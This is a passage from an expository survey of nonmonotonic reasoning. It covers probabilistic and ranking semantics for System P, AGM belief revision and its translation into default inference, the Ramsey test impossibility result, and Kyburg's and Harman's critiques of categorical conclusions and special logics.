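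If φ counts as a default conclusion whenever this limit is 1, the method satisfies every rule of System P, as Bacchus and colleagues prove. It also satisfies Rational Monotony, except where the limit does not exist. Information about penguins takes priority over information about birds, but penguins still inherit other properties of birds, such as being warm-blooded. In simple cases, the random-worlds method is closely related to the maximum-entropy method, and a maximum-entropy calculation often gives the same answer.

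The method also gives an answer about Nixon if there are figures for both groups. Suppose that a proportion α of Quakers and a proportion β of Republicans are pacifists, and that Nixon is the only person in both groups. The probability that he is a pacifist is then

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β))

If both proportions are 0.8, the result is about 0.94, because the method treats the two groups as independent evidence for the same conclusion. If "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" are both defaults, so that α is approximately 1 and β approximately 0, the probability has no limiting value, because it depends on which default has rarer exceptions. If exceptions are much rarer among Quakers, Nixon is a pacifist, and if they are much rarer among Republicans, he is not. If a reasoner states that the two defaults are equally strong, the probability is 1/2. Bacchus and colleagues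 consider the lack of a limiting value an advantage, since it shows exactly what information is missing.

Treating worlds equally is a substantial premise, however. The Nixon formula counts membership of a group as neutral evidence when half the group's members are pacifists. Suppose 20% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans were pacifists. The formula would then give Nixon only about a 6% probability of being a pacifist. But if only 10% of the whole population were pacifists, membership of either group would be evidence *for* pacifism. The probability would then be about 36% if the two pieces of evidence were independent. Unless the reasoner supplies the population figure, counting worlds equally in effect sets it at one half.

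Dubois and Prade object more generally that no single probability distribution can represent ignorance. If a reasoner knows only that a bird is red, blue or green, she does not know whether "red" is true or whether "red or blue" is true. Yet if she treats the colours equally, "red" has a probability of 1/3 and "red or blue" has a probability of 2/3. They also warn that a count of situations depends on how one describes them. If her language had only the categories "red" and "not red", the probability of red would be 1/2. The choice of categories does not affect the conclusion that red birds fly, but it does affect the figures the random-worlds method gives when evidence is thin.

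### Why so many readings give the same rules

By the mid-1990s, researchers had found that the rules of System P describe preferential models, ε-semantics, ranking functions and *possibility measures*. A possibility measure gives each situation a number from 0 to 1, and a proposition gets the highest number given to any situation where it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the agreement among these four approaches as a sign of how central the rules are.

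Friedman and Halpern explain the agreement with a more general notion, the *plausibility measure*, which gives each set of situations a value. The values need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable. The main requirement is that a set be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. A |~ B holds if A ∧ B is more plausible than A ∧ ¬B, or if A is completely implausible. Every plausibility measure, including ordinary probability, obeys Reflexivity, Left Logical Equivalence and Right Weakening.

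The other rules need a further condition. Let X, Y and Z be sets of situations that do not overlap, and let Pl(X) be the plausibility of X:

if Pl(X ∪ Y) > Pl(Z) and Pl(X ∪ Z) > Pl(Y), then Pl(X) > Pl(Y ∪ Z).

Suppose that in X both Ann and Bob come to the party, in Y only Ann comes, and in Z only Bob comes. The condition requires that if each of them is more likely to come than not, it is also more likely than not that both come. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for X, Y and Z violate it, because each person comes with probability 0.6 but both come with probability only 0.2. The condition implies that if X is more plausible than Y and more plausible than Z, it is also more plausible than the possibility that either Y or Z holds.

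Each reading satisfies this condition. The union of two surprising events of rank 1 also has rank 1, and the union of two possible events is only as possible as the more possible one. In ε-semantics, doubling a vanishing probability gives another vanishing probability. Friedman and Halpern prove that the rules of System P hold exactly when this condition does, along with the minor requirement that the union of two completely implausible sets is also completely implausible.

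They also show why these readings yield nothing beyond System P. A family of measures is *rich* if, for any list of mutually exclusive propositions, some measure in the family ranks each as strictly more plausible than the next and the last as completely implausible. A reasoner might accept only what holds in every measure in the family that fits her defaults. If the family is rich and satisfies the condition above, she can then draw exactly the conclusions that System P allows. Friedman and Halpern conclude that the agreement was almost inevitable.

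The agreement is weaker evidence for System P than it first appears, because the readings share their most important assumption. Someone who rejects the And rule because small risks add up will reject that assumption for the same reason. The result also explains why the stronger methods all go beyond the defaults. To draw more conclusions than System P allows, a reasoner has to exclude some measures in advance, for example by requiring certain facts to be independent, or choose a preferred measure, as System Z and the maximum-entropy method do.

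### Whether birds are almost certain to fly

An obvious objection to ε-semantics is that "birds fly" is true although the probability that a bird flies is well below 1, because so many birds are penguins, ostriches or chicks. On Asher and Pelletier's account, the default could be true even if no surviving bird could fly, which would make the probability zero.

A defender can reply that the high probabilities are only a device for working out which defaults follow from others, and that ranking functions serve the same purpose without them. To accept "birds fly", a reasoner needs only to find a flightless bird more surprising than one that flies. She can give flightless birds a rank of 1 and flying birds a rank of 0 without believing that flightless birds are one in a million, and she will still obey all the rules of System P.

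This answers the charge that the default is false, at least for a reasoner who would be surprised by an exception. It helps less with "lions have manes", since nobody is surprised by a lioness. It also loses an apparent advantage of Adams's reading. A rank of 1 does not measure how often flightless birds occur, so the reasoner no longer has an uncertainty premise from which to judge her risk of error.

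Ranks can also give the wrong answer about large groups. Suppose that, for each bird in a flock of a thousand, she gives rank 1 to the proposition that it cannot fly. Then "at least one of them cannot fly" also has rank 1, because a proposition is only as surprising as its least surprising case. She must therefore conclude that all thousand fly, even though she should expect about forty that do not if 96% of birds fly.

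## Nonmonotonic inference as belief revision

A reasoner can also justify the conclusion that Tweety flies by revising what she already believes. She adds the belief that Tweety is a bird and changes her other beliefs only as much as consistency requires. Her conclusions are the beliefs she then holds. The standard theory of such changes dates from 1985 and is called *AGM* after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had studied how changes of belief relate to conditional sentences.

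Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the problem with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. It follows that the bird is white. But the bird turns out to be black, so the user must give up at least one of the four statements, and logic alone does not determine which. If she gives up the one about European swans, she could still keep "all European swans except the one in the trap are white", or only the weaker "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white", and logic does not determine that choice either.

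### Three operations and eight postulates

Let K be the reasoner's belief set, which contains all its own logical consequences. AGM describes three ways to change it:

- **Expansion**, K + A, adds A and everything that follows from K and A together. If A contradicts K, the result is inconsistent and contains every sentence.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ A, removes A, along with enough other beliefs that A no longer follows from the rest.
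- **Revision**, K ∗ A, adds A and gives up earlier beliefs where necessary to keep the result consistent.

Expansion is ordinary deduction. Contraction and revision require choices, but a reasoner who has a method for either can use it to do the other. To revise by A, she removes ¬A and then adds A, so K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A. To contract by A, she keeps only the beliefs she would still hold after revising by ¬A.

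The guiding idea is that information is valuable, so a reasoner should not give it up unnecessarily. AGM does not single out one correct revision. It sets eight postulates for the result of revising K by A:

1. The result is a belief set.
2. It contains A. This postulate is called *success*.
3. It contains only what follows from K and A together.
4. If A is consistent with K, it contains everything that follows from K and A together.
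5. It is consistent, unless A contradicts itself.
6. It would be the same for any sentence logically equivalent to A.
7. Revising by "A and B" gives only what follows from K ∗ A and B together.
8. If B is consistent with K ∗ A, revising by "A and B" gives everything that follows from K ∗ A and B together.

Postulates 3 and 4 make revision the same as expansion when the news does not conflict with K. Postulates 7 and 8 apply the same idea to news in two parts. Suppose the reasoner works out what she would believe if Ann were coming to a party, and this leaves open whether Bob is coming. Then hearing "Ann and Bob are coming" should have the same effect as adding "Bob is coming" to those beliefs. Postulate 8 is disputed because it requires her to keep every conclusion that the further news does not contradict.

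### The translation

In *Relations between the logic of theory change and nonmonotonic logic* (1991), Makinson and Gärdenfors turned the resemblance between revision and nonmonotonic inference into a formal translation. For a fixed belief set K,

A |~ B exactly when B is in K ∗ A.

K is the set of conclusions that follow from no evidence or, more formally, from a tautology, ⊤. A reasoner who learns a tautology learns nothing new, so her beliefs stay the same. Lin explains in *Belief Revision Theory* that the translation pairs each relation |~ with exactly one initial belief set and one way of revising it.

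The usual notation omits the background theory K, on which the inference depends. In *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Lindström makes this dependence explicit by writing K as a subscript on the inference operation.

Under the translation, most of the postulates become rules for |~ that earlier researchers had already studied:

| Postulate | Rule for nonmonotonic inference |
|---|---|
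| 1. The result is a belief set | And, Right Weakening |
| 2. Success | Reflexivity |
| 3. Nothing beyond expansion | Special case of 7, with ⊤ as A |
| 4. Expansion if consistent | Special case of 8, with ⊤ as A |
| 5. Consistency | None in System P |
| 6. Equivalent news | Left Logical Equivalence |
| 7. Upper limit for "A and B" | Conditionalisation, equivalent to Or |
| 8. Lower limit for "A and B" | Rational Monotony |

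*Conditionalisation* is the rule that if A ∧ B |~ C, then A |~ B → C. To derive it from Or, suppose that A ∧ B |~ C. Then A ∧ B |~ B → C, because C implies B → C. Also, A ∧ ¬B |~ B → C, because ¬B implies B → C. Or then gives A |~ B → C, because (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B) is equivalent to A.

For the other direction, suppose that A |~ C and B |~ C. Since A is equivalent to (A ∨ B) ∧ A, conditionalisation gives A ∨ B |~ A → C. In the same way, A ∨ B |~ B → C. Reflexivity gives A ∨ B |~ A ∨ B, so A ∨ B |~ C follows by the And rule and Right Weakening.

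The fifth AGM postulate has no counterpart in System P, which allows a reasoner to treat a logically possible sentence, such as "Tweety is a penguin but not a bird", as impossible and to conclude anything from it. Under AGM she must be able to accept that sentence without contradicting herself, so she can revise any belief except a logical truth.

The other two rules of System P, Cut and Cautious Monotony, also follow. Cut follows from conditionalisation and And. For Cautious Monotony, suppose that A |~ B and A |~ C. If A |~ ¬B does not hold, Rational Monotony gives A ∧ B |~ C. If A |~ ¬B does hold, A supports both B and ¬B, so by the fifth postulate A is inconsistent, and anything follows from A ∧ B. AGM is therefore stronger than System P.

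### Tweety in both notations

Suppose the reasoner has no evidence about Tweety, but K contains three sentences:

- If Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies.
- If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety is a bird.
- If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety does not fly.

These are ordinary conditionals without exceptions. If Tweety were a penguin, Tweety would both fly and not fly, so K also contains "Tweety is not a penguin". In the two notations, her conclusions are:

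- ⊤ |~ ¬penguin, because ¬penguin is in K.
- bird |~ flies, because flies is in K ∗ bird. The news is consistent with K, so she simply adds it and deduces that Tweety flies.
- penguin |~ ¬flies, because ¬flies is in K ∗ penguin. This news contradicts K, so she gives up "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" and keeps the two conditionals about penguins.
- bird ∧ penguin |~ ¬flies, for the same reason.

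The postulates allow her to keep the conditional about birds and give up either of the other two instead, concluding that Tweety is a penguin that flies or a penguin that is not a bird. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) likewise notes that AGM permits all three choices in its own Tweety example. System P gives a definite answer only because it starts with the default "penguins do not fly", which under the translation already states what K ∗ penguin contains.

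When she learns that Tweety is a bird, the step to "Tweety flies" is deductive. The risk lies in her belief that if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies, which she held before she had any evidence about Tweety. AGM does not explain why she was entitled to that belief, and Gärdenfors notes that a sentence can be accepted without any justification or support. K also does not contain the answer to Kyburg's question of how often this kind of belief turns out to be false.

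In the original story, she withdraws "Tweety flies" and keeps all her premises. In the translation, she also gives up one of the beliefs in K, the conditional about Tweety. She keeps the default "birds normally fly", but this default is now the fact that revising K by "Tweety is a bird" would lead her to believe that Tweety flies, not a sentence in K.

### Choosing what to give up

The obvious way to give up as little of K as possible is to find the largest parts of it that are consistent with the new information. There are usually several such parts, and the two simplest ways of dealing with this both fail.

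One option is to pick a single largest part. Suppose the reasoner believes that Tweety is not a penguin and has no opinion about the weather in Lima. Because K contains all its consequences, it contains both "either Tweety is not a penguin or it is raining in Lima" and "either Tweety is not a penguin or it is not raining in Lima". Together these imply that Tweety is not a penguin, so when she learns that Tweety is a penguin, she can keep only one of them. Combined with the new belief, the one she keeps implies either that it is raining in Lima or that it is not. The same happens with every other question, so she ends up with an opinion on everything.

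The other is to keep only what all the largest parts have in common, which theorists call *full meet revision*. She loses far too much this way. Suppose she did believe that it was raining in Lima. Some of the largest parts contain "either Tweety is not a penguin or it is not raining in Lima", and these cannot also contain her belief about the rain, so she loses it. When news contradicts K, this method leaves her with only the news and its logical consequences.

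AGM's solution is to rank the largest parts and keep what the best ones have in common. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that if the ranking is transitive, this method produces exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates. Lin objects that if the ranking measures how good each part is as a set of beliefs to keep, what the best parts have in common may not be among the best. Gärdenfors suggested that the ranking measures "epistemic importance" instead, but Lin replies that Gärdenfors still has to explain what this is and why it should govern what people give up.

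A simpler method ranks individual sentences by how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up, which Gärdenfors and Makinson call *epistemic entrenchment*. Let A < B mean that B is more entrenched than A. The ranking must be transitive and must meet four further conditions:

- If A implies B, then B is at least as entrenched as A, because she cannot give up B and keep A.
- "A and B" is as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two, because giving up either one is enough to give up the conjunction.
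- Sentences she does not believe are at the bottom.
- Only logical truths are at the top.

To revise by A, a reasoner keeps the beliefs that are more entrenched than ¬A, adds A, and draws the consequences. Gärdenfors and Makinson's original test for which beliefs to keep was more complicated, but Gärdenfors reports a proof by Hans Rott that this one gives the same revisions. These are also exactly the revisions that satisfy the eight postulates.

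Entrenchment differs from probability. Gärdenfors says that a reasoner may assign every sentence in K the highest possible probability and still consider some more important for planning or scientific inquiry. A belief can therefore be hard to give up because it is useful, even if the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for other beliefs.

Theories of this kind need an entrenchment ranking, and Nebel (1991), in *Belief Revision and Default Reasoning*, sees no obvious natural way to arrive at one. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objects that these theories make strong assumptions about what information is available to guide revisions. One proposal starts by ranking the most detailed "either-or" statements that follow from K, each of which mentions every basic fact. With twenty yes-or-no facts, there could be about a million of these statements.

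A reasoner who already has a set of defaults can derive the ranking from them. Booth's *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* starts with someone who believes only logical truths. She revises her ranking by each group of defaults in turn, from least to most specific, with later revisions taking priority. The result is the lexicographic closure, which lets her conclude that penguins have wings. The original AGM theory does not cover such repeated revision of a ranking.

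### Expectations as hidden premises

In 1994, Gärdenfors and Makinson used a similar ranking to explain nonmonotonic inference directly. People reason not only from what someone has just told them but also from what they *expect*, which includes their firm beliefs and anything else plausible enough to rely on until it conflicts with the premises. Let A < B now mean that the reasoner expects B more strongly than A. Then

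A |~ C exactly when C follows, by classical logic, from A together with every B such that ¬A < B.

The ranking must still be transitive and meet the conditions on implication and conjunction. The resulting inferences satisfy System P and Rational Monotony. If the reasoner cannot compare some of her expectations, Rational Monotony may fail.

The table gives one such ranking for Tweety. The levels only show the order, and a higher number means a stronger expectation.

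| Expectation | Level | Used if Tweety is a bird? | Used if Tweety is a penguin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a penguin, a bird | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| If a penguin, does not fly | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| If a bird, flies | 1 | Yes | No |
| Not a penguin | 1 | Yes | No |
| Not a bird | 0 | No | No |

If the premise is that Tweety is a bird, the reasoner may use every expectation ranked above "not a bird", and deduces that Tweety flies. If the premise is that Tweety is a penguin, she may use only those ranked above "not a penguin". This leaves the two conditionals about penguins, from which she deduces that Tweety is a bird that does not fly.

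The premise can never contradict the expectations she uses. The first three rows together imply "not a penguin", so the conditions on implication and conjunction require her to expect "not a penguin" at least as strongly as the weakest of the three. She therefore has to set that weakest expectation aside, because it is not stronger than "not a penguin".

The ranking also shows where the drowning problem comes from. Suppose the default "if a bird, has wings" is also at level 1. She then has to set it aside for penguins, so she can't conclude that they have wings. If she expects birds to have wings more strongly than she expects them to fly, she can put the wings default at level 2 and draw the conclusion. She can't make this distinction with rational closure, which computes the ranking from the defaults alone.

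This account makes the hidden premises visible, so someone who doubts that Tweety flies can see that the conclusion depends on "if it is a bird, it flies" and can ask what supports it. But the levels, like the ranks of surprise, do not show how often an expectation is wrong, so they are not an uncertainty premise. They also share the ranks' difficulty with large groups.

### Two conceptions of what follows

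Gärdenfors and Makinson's formula leaves open what kind of relation nonmonotonic consequence is. Stalnaker's *What is a Nonmonotonic Consequence Relation?* (1994) contrasts two conceptions of it.

On one view, a sentence has an *implicit content* as well as the explicit content it has in ordinary logic. B is a nonmonotonic consequence of A if it follows deductively from the implicit content of A. Circumscription fits this view because it adds a premise to A and then uses ordinary logic. In McCarthy's river puzzle, for example, the text conveys by convention that there is no bridge.

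On the other conception, B is a nonmonotonic consequence of A if a reasoner should accept B after revising her beliefs to accept A. A has only its ordinary content, and any further support for B comes from what she already believed.

The two conceptions explain withdrawal differently. If "Tweety is a bird" implicitly conveys that Tweety is a normal bird, then "Tweety is a bird and a penguin" does not simply add to that message, because it no longer conveys that Tweety is normal. The first inference remains valid, but its premise has been replaced. If Tweety is a penguin, the implicit content of the first message was false, and the speaker may have misled the listener. On the revision conception, the listener changes her mind, and any mistake was in her own earlier beliefs.

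They also require different evidence. To defend a conclusion drawn from implicit content, one would show that speakers and listeners share the convention. The travel agent, for example, could point out that timetables normally list every flight. To defend a conclusion reached by revision, one would show that the earlier beliefs were reasonable. Someone watching an unfamiliar bird could not rely on a convention alone, because nobody has told her anything.

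### Change over time and change of premises

Treating nonmonotonic inference as belief revision makes it easy to confuse two kinds of nonmonotonicity, which Nebel distinguishes using Doyle's terms. *Temporal* nonmonotonicity means that a reasoner may lose beliefs as time passes. For example, she may believe on Monday that a swan is white and no longer believe it on Tuesday. *Logical* nonmonotonicity means that a stronger premise may support fewer conclusions. Here we compare K ∗ bird with K ∗ (bird ∧ penguin), two revisions of the same K, and the reasoner need not have made either one.

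Nebel shows that anyone who revises beliefs as AGM requires will nearly always display the logical kind of nonmonotonicity, in which a stronger premise can remove a conclusion. Suppose a reasoner with consistent beliefs believes B, which is not a logical truth. Revising by ⊤ leaves her beliefs unchanged, so ⊤ |~ B. If stronger premises never removed conclusions, then ¬B |~ B would follow, since ¬B is stronger than ⊤. By success, ¬B |~ ¬B, so learning ¬B would make her beliefs contradictory. This would violate the fifth postulate, because ¬B is logically possible. The only exceptions are reasoners who believe only logical truths and those whose beliefs are already inconsistent.

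The translation covers only single revisions that start from K. Suppose the reasoner first learns that Tweety is a bird, and later that Tweety is a penguin. After the first revision she believes that Tweety is not a penguin, so the second fact contradicts her beliefs. The eight postulates do not require her to end up with the same beliefs she would have had if she had learned both facts at once.

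Nebel also proved that some systems of default reasoning are equivalent to a form of revision. In his example, a suspect claims to have gone swimming at the beach. The investigator has three beliefs, in order of priority:

1. Anyone who goes swimming at the beach when the sun is shining gets a tan.
2. The sun was shining.
3. The suspect went swimming at the beach.

She then observes that the suspect has no tan. Starting with the highest priority, she keeps as many beliefs as are consistent with this observation. She can keep the first two but not the third, and concludes that the suspect lied.

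This is also how a reasoner uses defaults in a system that Poole proposed in 1988 and Brewka extended. The defaults are ordinary sentences that the reasoner may assume as long as they are consistent with the facts. Poole gives them all the same priority, while Brewka ranks them. If the investigator's three beliefs are the defaults and the missing tan is the fact, she reaches the same conclusions. Nebel proved that for a finite number of sentences in propositional logic, revising by the facts gives exactly the skeptical conclusions of the default theory.

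Makinson and Gärdenfors had already found that Poole's method is nearly identical to full meet revision, which keeps almost nothing when new information contradicts K. They applied the method to sets containing all their own consequences, such as the disjunctions about Lima, whereas Nebel applies it only to the sentences that someone has written down. The result then depends on how those sentences are written, and it may violate the eighth postulate. It satisfies all eight if no two sentences have the same priority.

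### Why defaults resist becoming ordinary beliefs

So far, the default "birds normally fly" has been outside K, as part of the reasoner's method of revision. It seems natural to put it inside, since people do appear to believe defaults. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested a way to judge conditionals that would do this. To decide whether to accept "if A, then B", a person supposes that A is true, adjusts her other beliefs as little as consistency requires, and checks whether she now believes B. In AGM terms, with A > B for the conditional, the *Ramsey test* is

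A > B is in K exactly when B is in K ∗ A.

By the translation, A > B would then be in K exactly when A |~ B, and a default would be one more sentence that the reasoner believes. But in 1986 Gärdenfors proved that the test conflicts with *preservation*, which requires a reasoner to keep all her beliefs when the news is consistent with them. Preservation is essentially the fourth postulate.

An example shows how the conflict arises. Ann, Bob and Carol start with the same beliefs about a bird behind a screen, which leave open whether it is a robin, a penguin or an ostrich. Ann then learns that it is a robin or a penguin, Bob that it is a robin or an ostrich, and Carol that it is a robin. Each adds their own news to the shared beliefs. Carol's news implies both Ann's and Bob's, so her belief set contains everything in theirs.

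Now suppose each of them were to learn that the bird is a penguin or an ostrich.

1. This is consistent with Ann's beliefs. By preservation she still believes that the bird is a robin or a penguin, so she concludes that it is a penguin.
2. For the same reason, Bob concludes that it is an ostrich.
3. By the Ramsey test, Ann therefore already believes "if it is a penguin or an ostrich, it is a penguin", and Bob already believes "if it is a penguin or an ostrich, it is an ostrich".
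4. Carol's belief set contains everything in theirs, so it contains both conditionals.
5. By the Ramsey test again, Carol would have to conclude that the bird is both a penguin and an ostrich, although the news itself was consistent.

Gärdenfors proved that the two principles, together with success and a weak version of the consistency postulate, can hold only in trivial cases, where no belief set leaves open three mutually exclusive possibilities of this kind. *Belief Revision, Non-Monotonic Reasoning, and the Ramsey Test* calls the background assumptions "arguably innocuous".

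The fourth step is the suspicious one. Carol believes that the bird is a robin or a penguin only because she believes it is a robin. If she had to give up "robin", she would have no reason to prefer "penguin" to "ostrich", so she should not share Ann's conditional. Ann's conditional depends on what Ann does *not* believe as well as on what she does. *Dynamic Descriptors* calls facts about what someone believes *static* information, and facts about how her beliefs would change *dynamic* information. For example, it is static information that a friend believes she is in excellent health, and dynamic information that she would stop believing it if her doctor found signs of a serious disease. The Ramsey test puts both kinds into one set and treats them alike.

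Gärdenfors describes two ways to keep the test. Charles Cross and Richmond Thomason use a logic with four truth values and allow people to revise only by basic sentences and their negations. "It is a penguin or an ostrich" is not a basic sentence, so this restriction blocks the argument about Carol. Michael Morreau replaces revision with *updating*, a method for news that the world has changed. Suppose that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and a robot then puts the book there. Under revision, we would keep all our earlier beliefs, because the news is consistent with them, and conclude that the magazine is not on the table. But the magazine may have already been there when the robot added the book. Updating allows for this, so it violates preservation and avoids the conflict.

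Kraus and colleagues avoid the problem by treating A |~ B as a statement about the reasoner's inferences, so it cannot itself appear on either side of |~. As a result, the reasoner cannot learn a default the way she learns a fact. If a zoologist tells her that penguins normally do not fly, her language has no sentence for this that she could use to revise K, so she has to change her ranking instead.

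## The case against categorical conclusions and against a special logic

Some critics say a reasoner should never conclude outright that Tweety flies. Others accept the conclusion but say she does not need a new logic to draw or withdraw it.

### Averaging over an accepted premise

According to Kyburg, Carnap granted that people seem to argue for flat conclusions, but regarded their arguments as shorthand for reasoning that ends in a probability. Cheeseman seems to have taken the same view in artificial intelligence. In *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning* (1983), Rich proposed treating defaults as statements of likelihood, in the style of Mycin, a medical program that attached a number to each conclusion. In *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?*, Nutter made the related complaint that nonmonotonic systems lose the distinction between a fully justified inference and a reasonable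 presumption.

Even an argument that ends in a probability usually has some flat premises, such as "the test was positive". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to do without these too. If an observation raises the probability of E to q without making E certain, the new probability of H is

P′(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | ¬E)

Someone who glimpses a bird in poor light can therefore become 70% sure that it is a penguin, and adjust her other probabilities, without accepting that it is one.

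Kyburg uses the same kind of average to remove an accepted premise from an argument. In his picnic example, two people work out the chance of rain from the air pressure, which they have inferred from a barometer. Let L be "the pressure is low", R "it will rain", and E all their evidence, including the barometer reading but not L. Then

P(R | E) = P(L | E) × P(R | L ∧ E) + P(¬L | E) × P(R | ¬L ∧ E)

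Suppose the reading makes it 98% probable that the pressure is low (L), and the probability of rain is 0.9 if the pressure is low and 0.2 if it is not. Someone who accepts L puts the probability of rain at 0.9, while someone who averages over both cases puts it at 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.886. The two answers cannot differ by more than the probability that the accepted premise is false, which here is 0.02.

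The method works only if the two people can combine what they know about barometers and about weather into a single distribution, which Kyburg says requires much more than that the two bodies of knowledge be consistent. A high value for a statement must also go with a low value for its negation, as it does in probability and, Kyburg thinks, in its main rivals. To calculate the average, they also need the chance of rain if the barometer has misled them, which they could otherwise ignore.

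### Two accepted premises at once

Removing two premises can change the result much more. In Kyburg's example, a Frisbee team is considering whether to invite John. Natural athletic ability matters but practice doesn't, and almost everyone under six feet tall who weighs more than 250 pounds is unathletic. The captain accepts that John fits this description and decides not to invite him. But she inferred his height and weight from two instruments, and each reading gives barely enough support for her to accept its conclusion.

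Without the two premises, she has to consider four cases. Kyburg gives no figures, but suppose that each conclusion has a probability of 0.9, that the errors are independent, and that the chances of being unathletic are as follows:

| John is | Probability | Chance that he is unathletic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| under six feet and over 250 pounds | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.770 |
| under six feet only | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
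| over 250 pounds only | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.036 |
| neither | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

The products add up to about 0.83, compared with 0.95 if she accepts both premises. Suppose that an athletic recruit would help the team seven times as much as an unathletic one would harm it. The captain should then invite John if the probability that he is unathletic is below 7/8, or 0.875. That probability is 0.885 if she doubts only his weight and 0.895 if she doubts only his height, so she should leave him out. If she doubts both, she should invite him. Accepting both premises therefore leads her to the wrong decision, even though doubting either one alone would not change it.

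Kyburg blames the original argument for the discrepancy, not the averaging. The captain's reasons for each premise did not justify accepting both at once, so she was not entitled to rely on the pair. He admits that one possible lesson is to avoid categorical arguments entirely.

### Kyburg's reasons for keeping flat conclusions

Kyburg nevertheless gives five arguments for keeping categorical conclusions. One is that a shorthand can be useful even if it is only an approximation. Another is that people accept well-supported statements outright, and that our habits of thought have developed over thousands of years and mostly work. Carnap could agree with both arguments and still say that categorical conclusions are shorthand.

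A more serious argument is that a reasoner who may never accept a premise on fallible grounds can use only premises about the case that no later evidence could overturn. She must also be able to combine any number of them without losing certainty. Kyburg doubts that any statement with real content meets this standard, since even a judgment about what one sees can be wrong.

Jeffrey's rule is an answer to this, because it does not require evidence to be certain. In *Probabilistic Inference*, Kyburg concedes that a person or machine could in principle give every factual statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1. But he considers this impractical except in trivial domains, and nobody does it. Scientists attach no probability to the principle that the forces on a static body add up to zero. Someone who measures a rod does not write "with probability 0.9, the reading was 4.30" or keep the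 data once used to estimate the instrument's errors.

Kyburg's fourth argument is that engineering reasoning would take an enormous amount of work if it started from raw perceptions instead of measured quantities. Each accepted premise that the engineer removes also doubles the number of cases, so removing k premises leaves a sum of 2^k terms. Ten premises give 1,024 terms, and twenty give more than a million. The most direct method computes every term, but someone who knows which facts are irrelevant to which others can often avoid listing every case, as Pearl's probability networks do. The amount of work therefore depends on the problem.

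The last argument concerns the source of the probabilities. If they are only the reasoner's opinions, two people with different opinions cannot use an argument based on them to reach agreement. If they come from a general principle, such as treating all possibilities equally, everyone has to accept the resulting probabilities. Kyburg finds the first option too liberal and the second too dictatorial. He prefers probabilities that scientists have established from public data. But scientists need a categorical argument to accept such a figure, for example a medical test's accuracy, as the insurer did.

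Carnap's side will find this the hardest of the five to answer, because the kind of argument they want to use instead itself contains a flat conclusion. They can reply that the test's accuracy should have a probability distribution too, and that people who start with different opinions tend to converge as they share more data. But people often have to decide before they converge. Kyburg's arguments make a good case for accepting some statements outright at a level of probability that suits the purpose, but not for accepting "Tweety flies" when nobody has stated a level.

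### Implication and changes of mind

The objection to a special logic is as old as the field. Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, called the technical work "wonderfully impressive" but argued that its motivation confused proof theory with epistemology. Proof theory studies which statements can be derived from others, and epistemology studies, among other things, what a person should believe. Whether to keep believing that Tweety flies after hearing about penguins is an epistemological question.

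The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew a similar distinction in *Change of View* (1986). Implication is a relation between statements, while reasoning is something people do that changes their beliefs. Suppose a man believes that if his keys are not on the hook, they are in his coat. He sees that they are not on the hook, so his beliefs imply that they are in his coat. But if he has just emptied the coat without finding them, he should give up the conditional instead of drawing the conclusion. His original beliefs still imply that conclusion, so explaining his change of mind does not require a nonmonotonic kind of implication.

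A defender of nonmonotonic logic can object that this man gives up a premise, whereas someone who withdraws "Tweety flies" keeps all her premises. Harman's side can answer that she gives up an unstated assumption, such as that Tweety is a normal bird. Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory of expectations makes such assumptions explicit, and with them included, each conclusion follows by ordinary logic.

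Drew McDermott, who published one of the first nonmonotonic logics with Jon Doyle in 1980, later turned against the field. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he attacked *logicism*, the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Reichgelt (1987) lists McCarthy, Moore and McDermott himself among the people who had adopted this view. By then Hanks and McDermott had shown that the logics gave much weaker conclusions about the Yale shooting problem than the two had intended. McDermott also deplored that no program can always compute the conclusions of a nonmonotonic logic. He regretfully decided that researchers would have to start writing programs without first setting out in logic the knowledge the programs would need.

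In *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), Israel compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist who becomes more anti-Communist than a born conservative, but added that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type exactly. McCarthy remained a logicist, though he conceded in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that it wasn't obvious how to set up a general logical framework for common-sense physics. McDermott's change of mind shows how discouraging the early results were, but it is weaker evidence about logic itself, since programmers later handled such examples with a version of Reiter's default.

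Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott and, citing Harman, argued that logicists mistake reasoning, which is one of an agent's activities, for part of the agent's structure. Most of the deductions a reasoner could make at any moment would waste her time, so she needs aims as well as beliefs to choose among them. Doyle therefore described a default as a preference for making a particular assumption. Doyle (1994) went further and held that the basic concepts of nonmonotonic reasoning have little to do with logic or belief.

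These criticisms apply to the idea that a change of mind is a kind of proof. They do not affect a theorist who reads A |~ B in terms of belief revision, because on that reading A |~ B is already a claim in epistemology. The rules of System P could be correct for such claims, and whether to call those rules a logic is largely a question of terminology.

### Morgan's first proof

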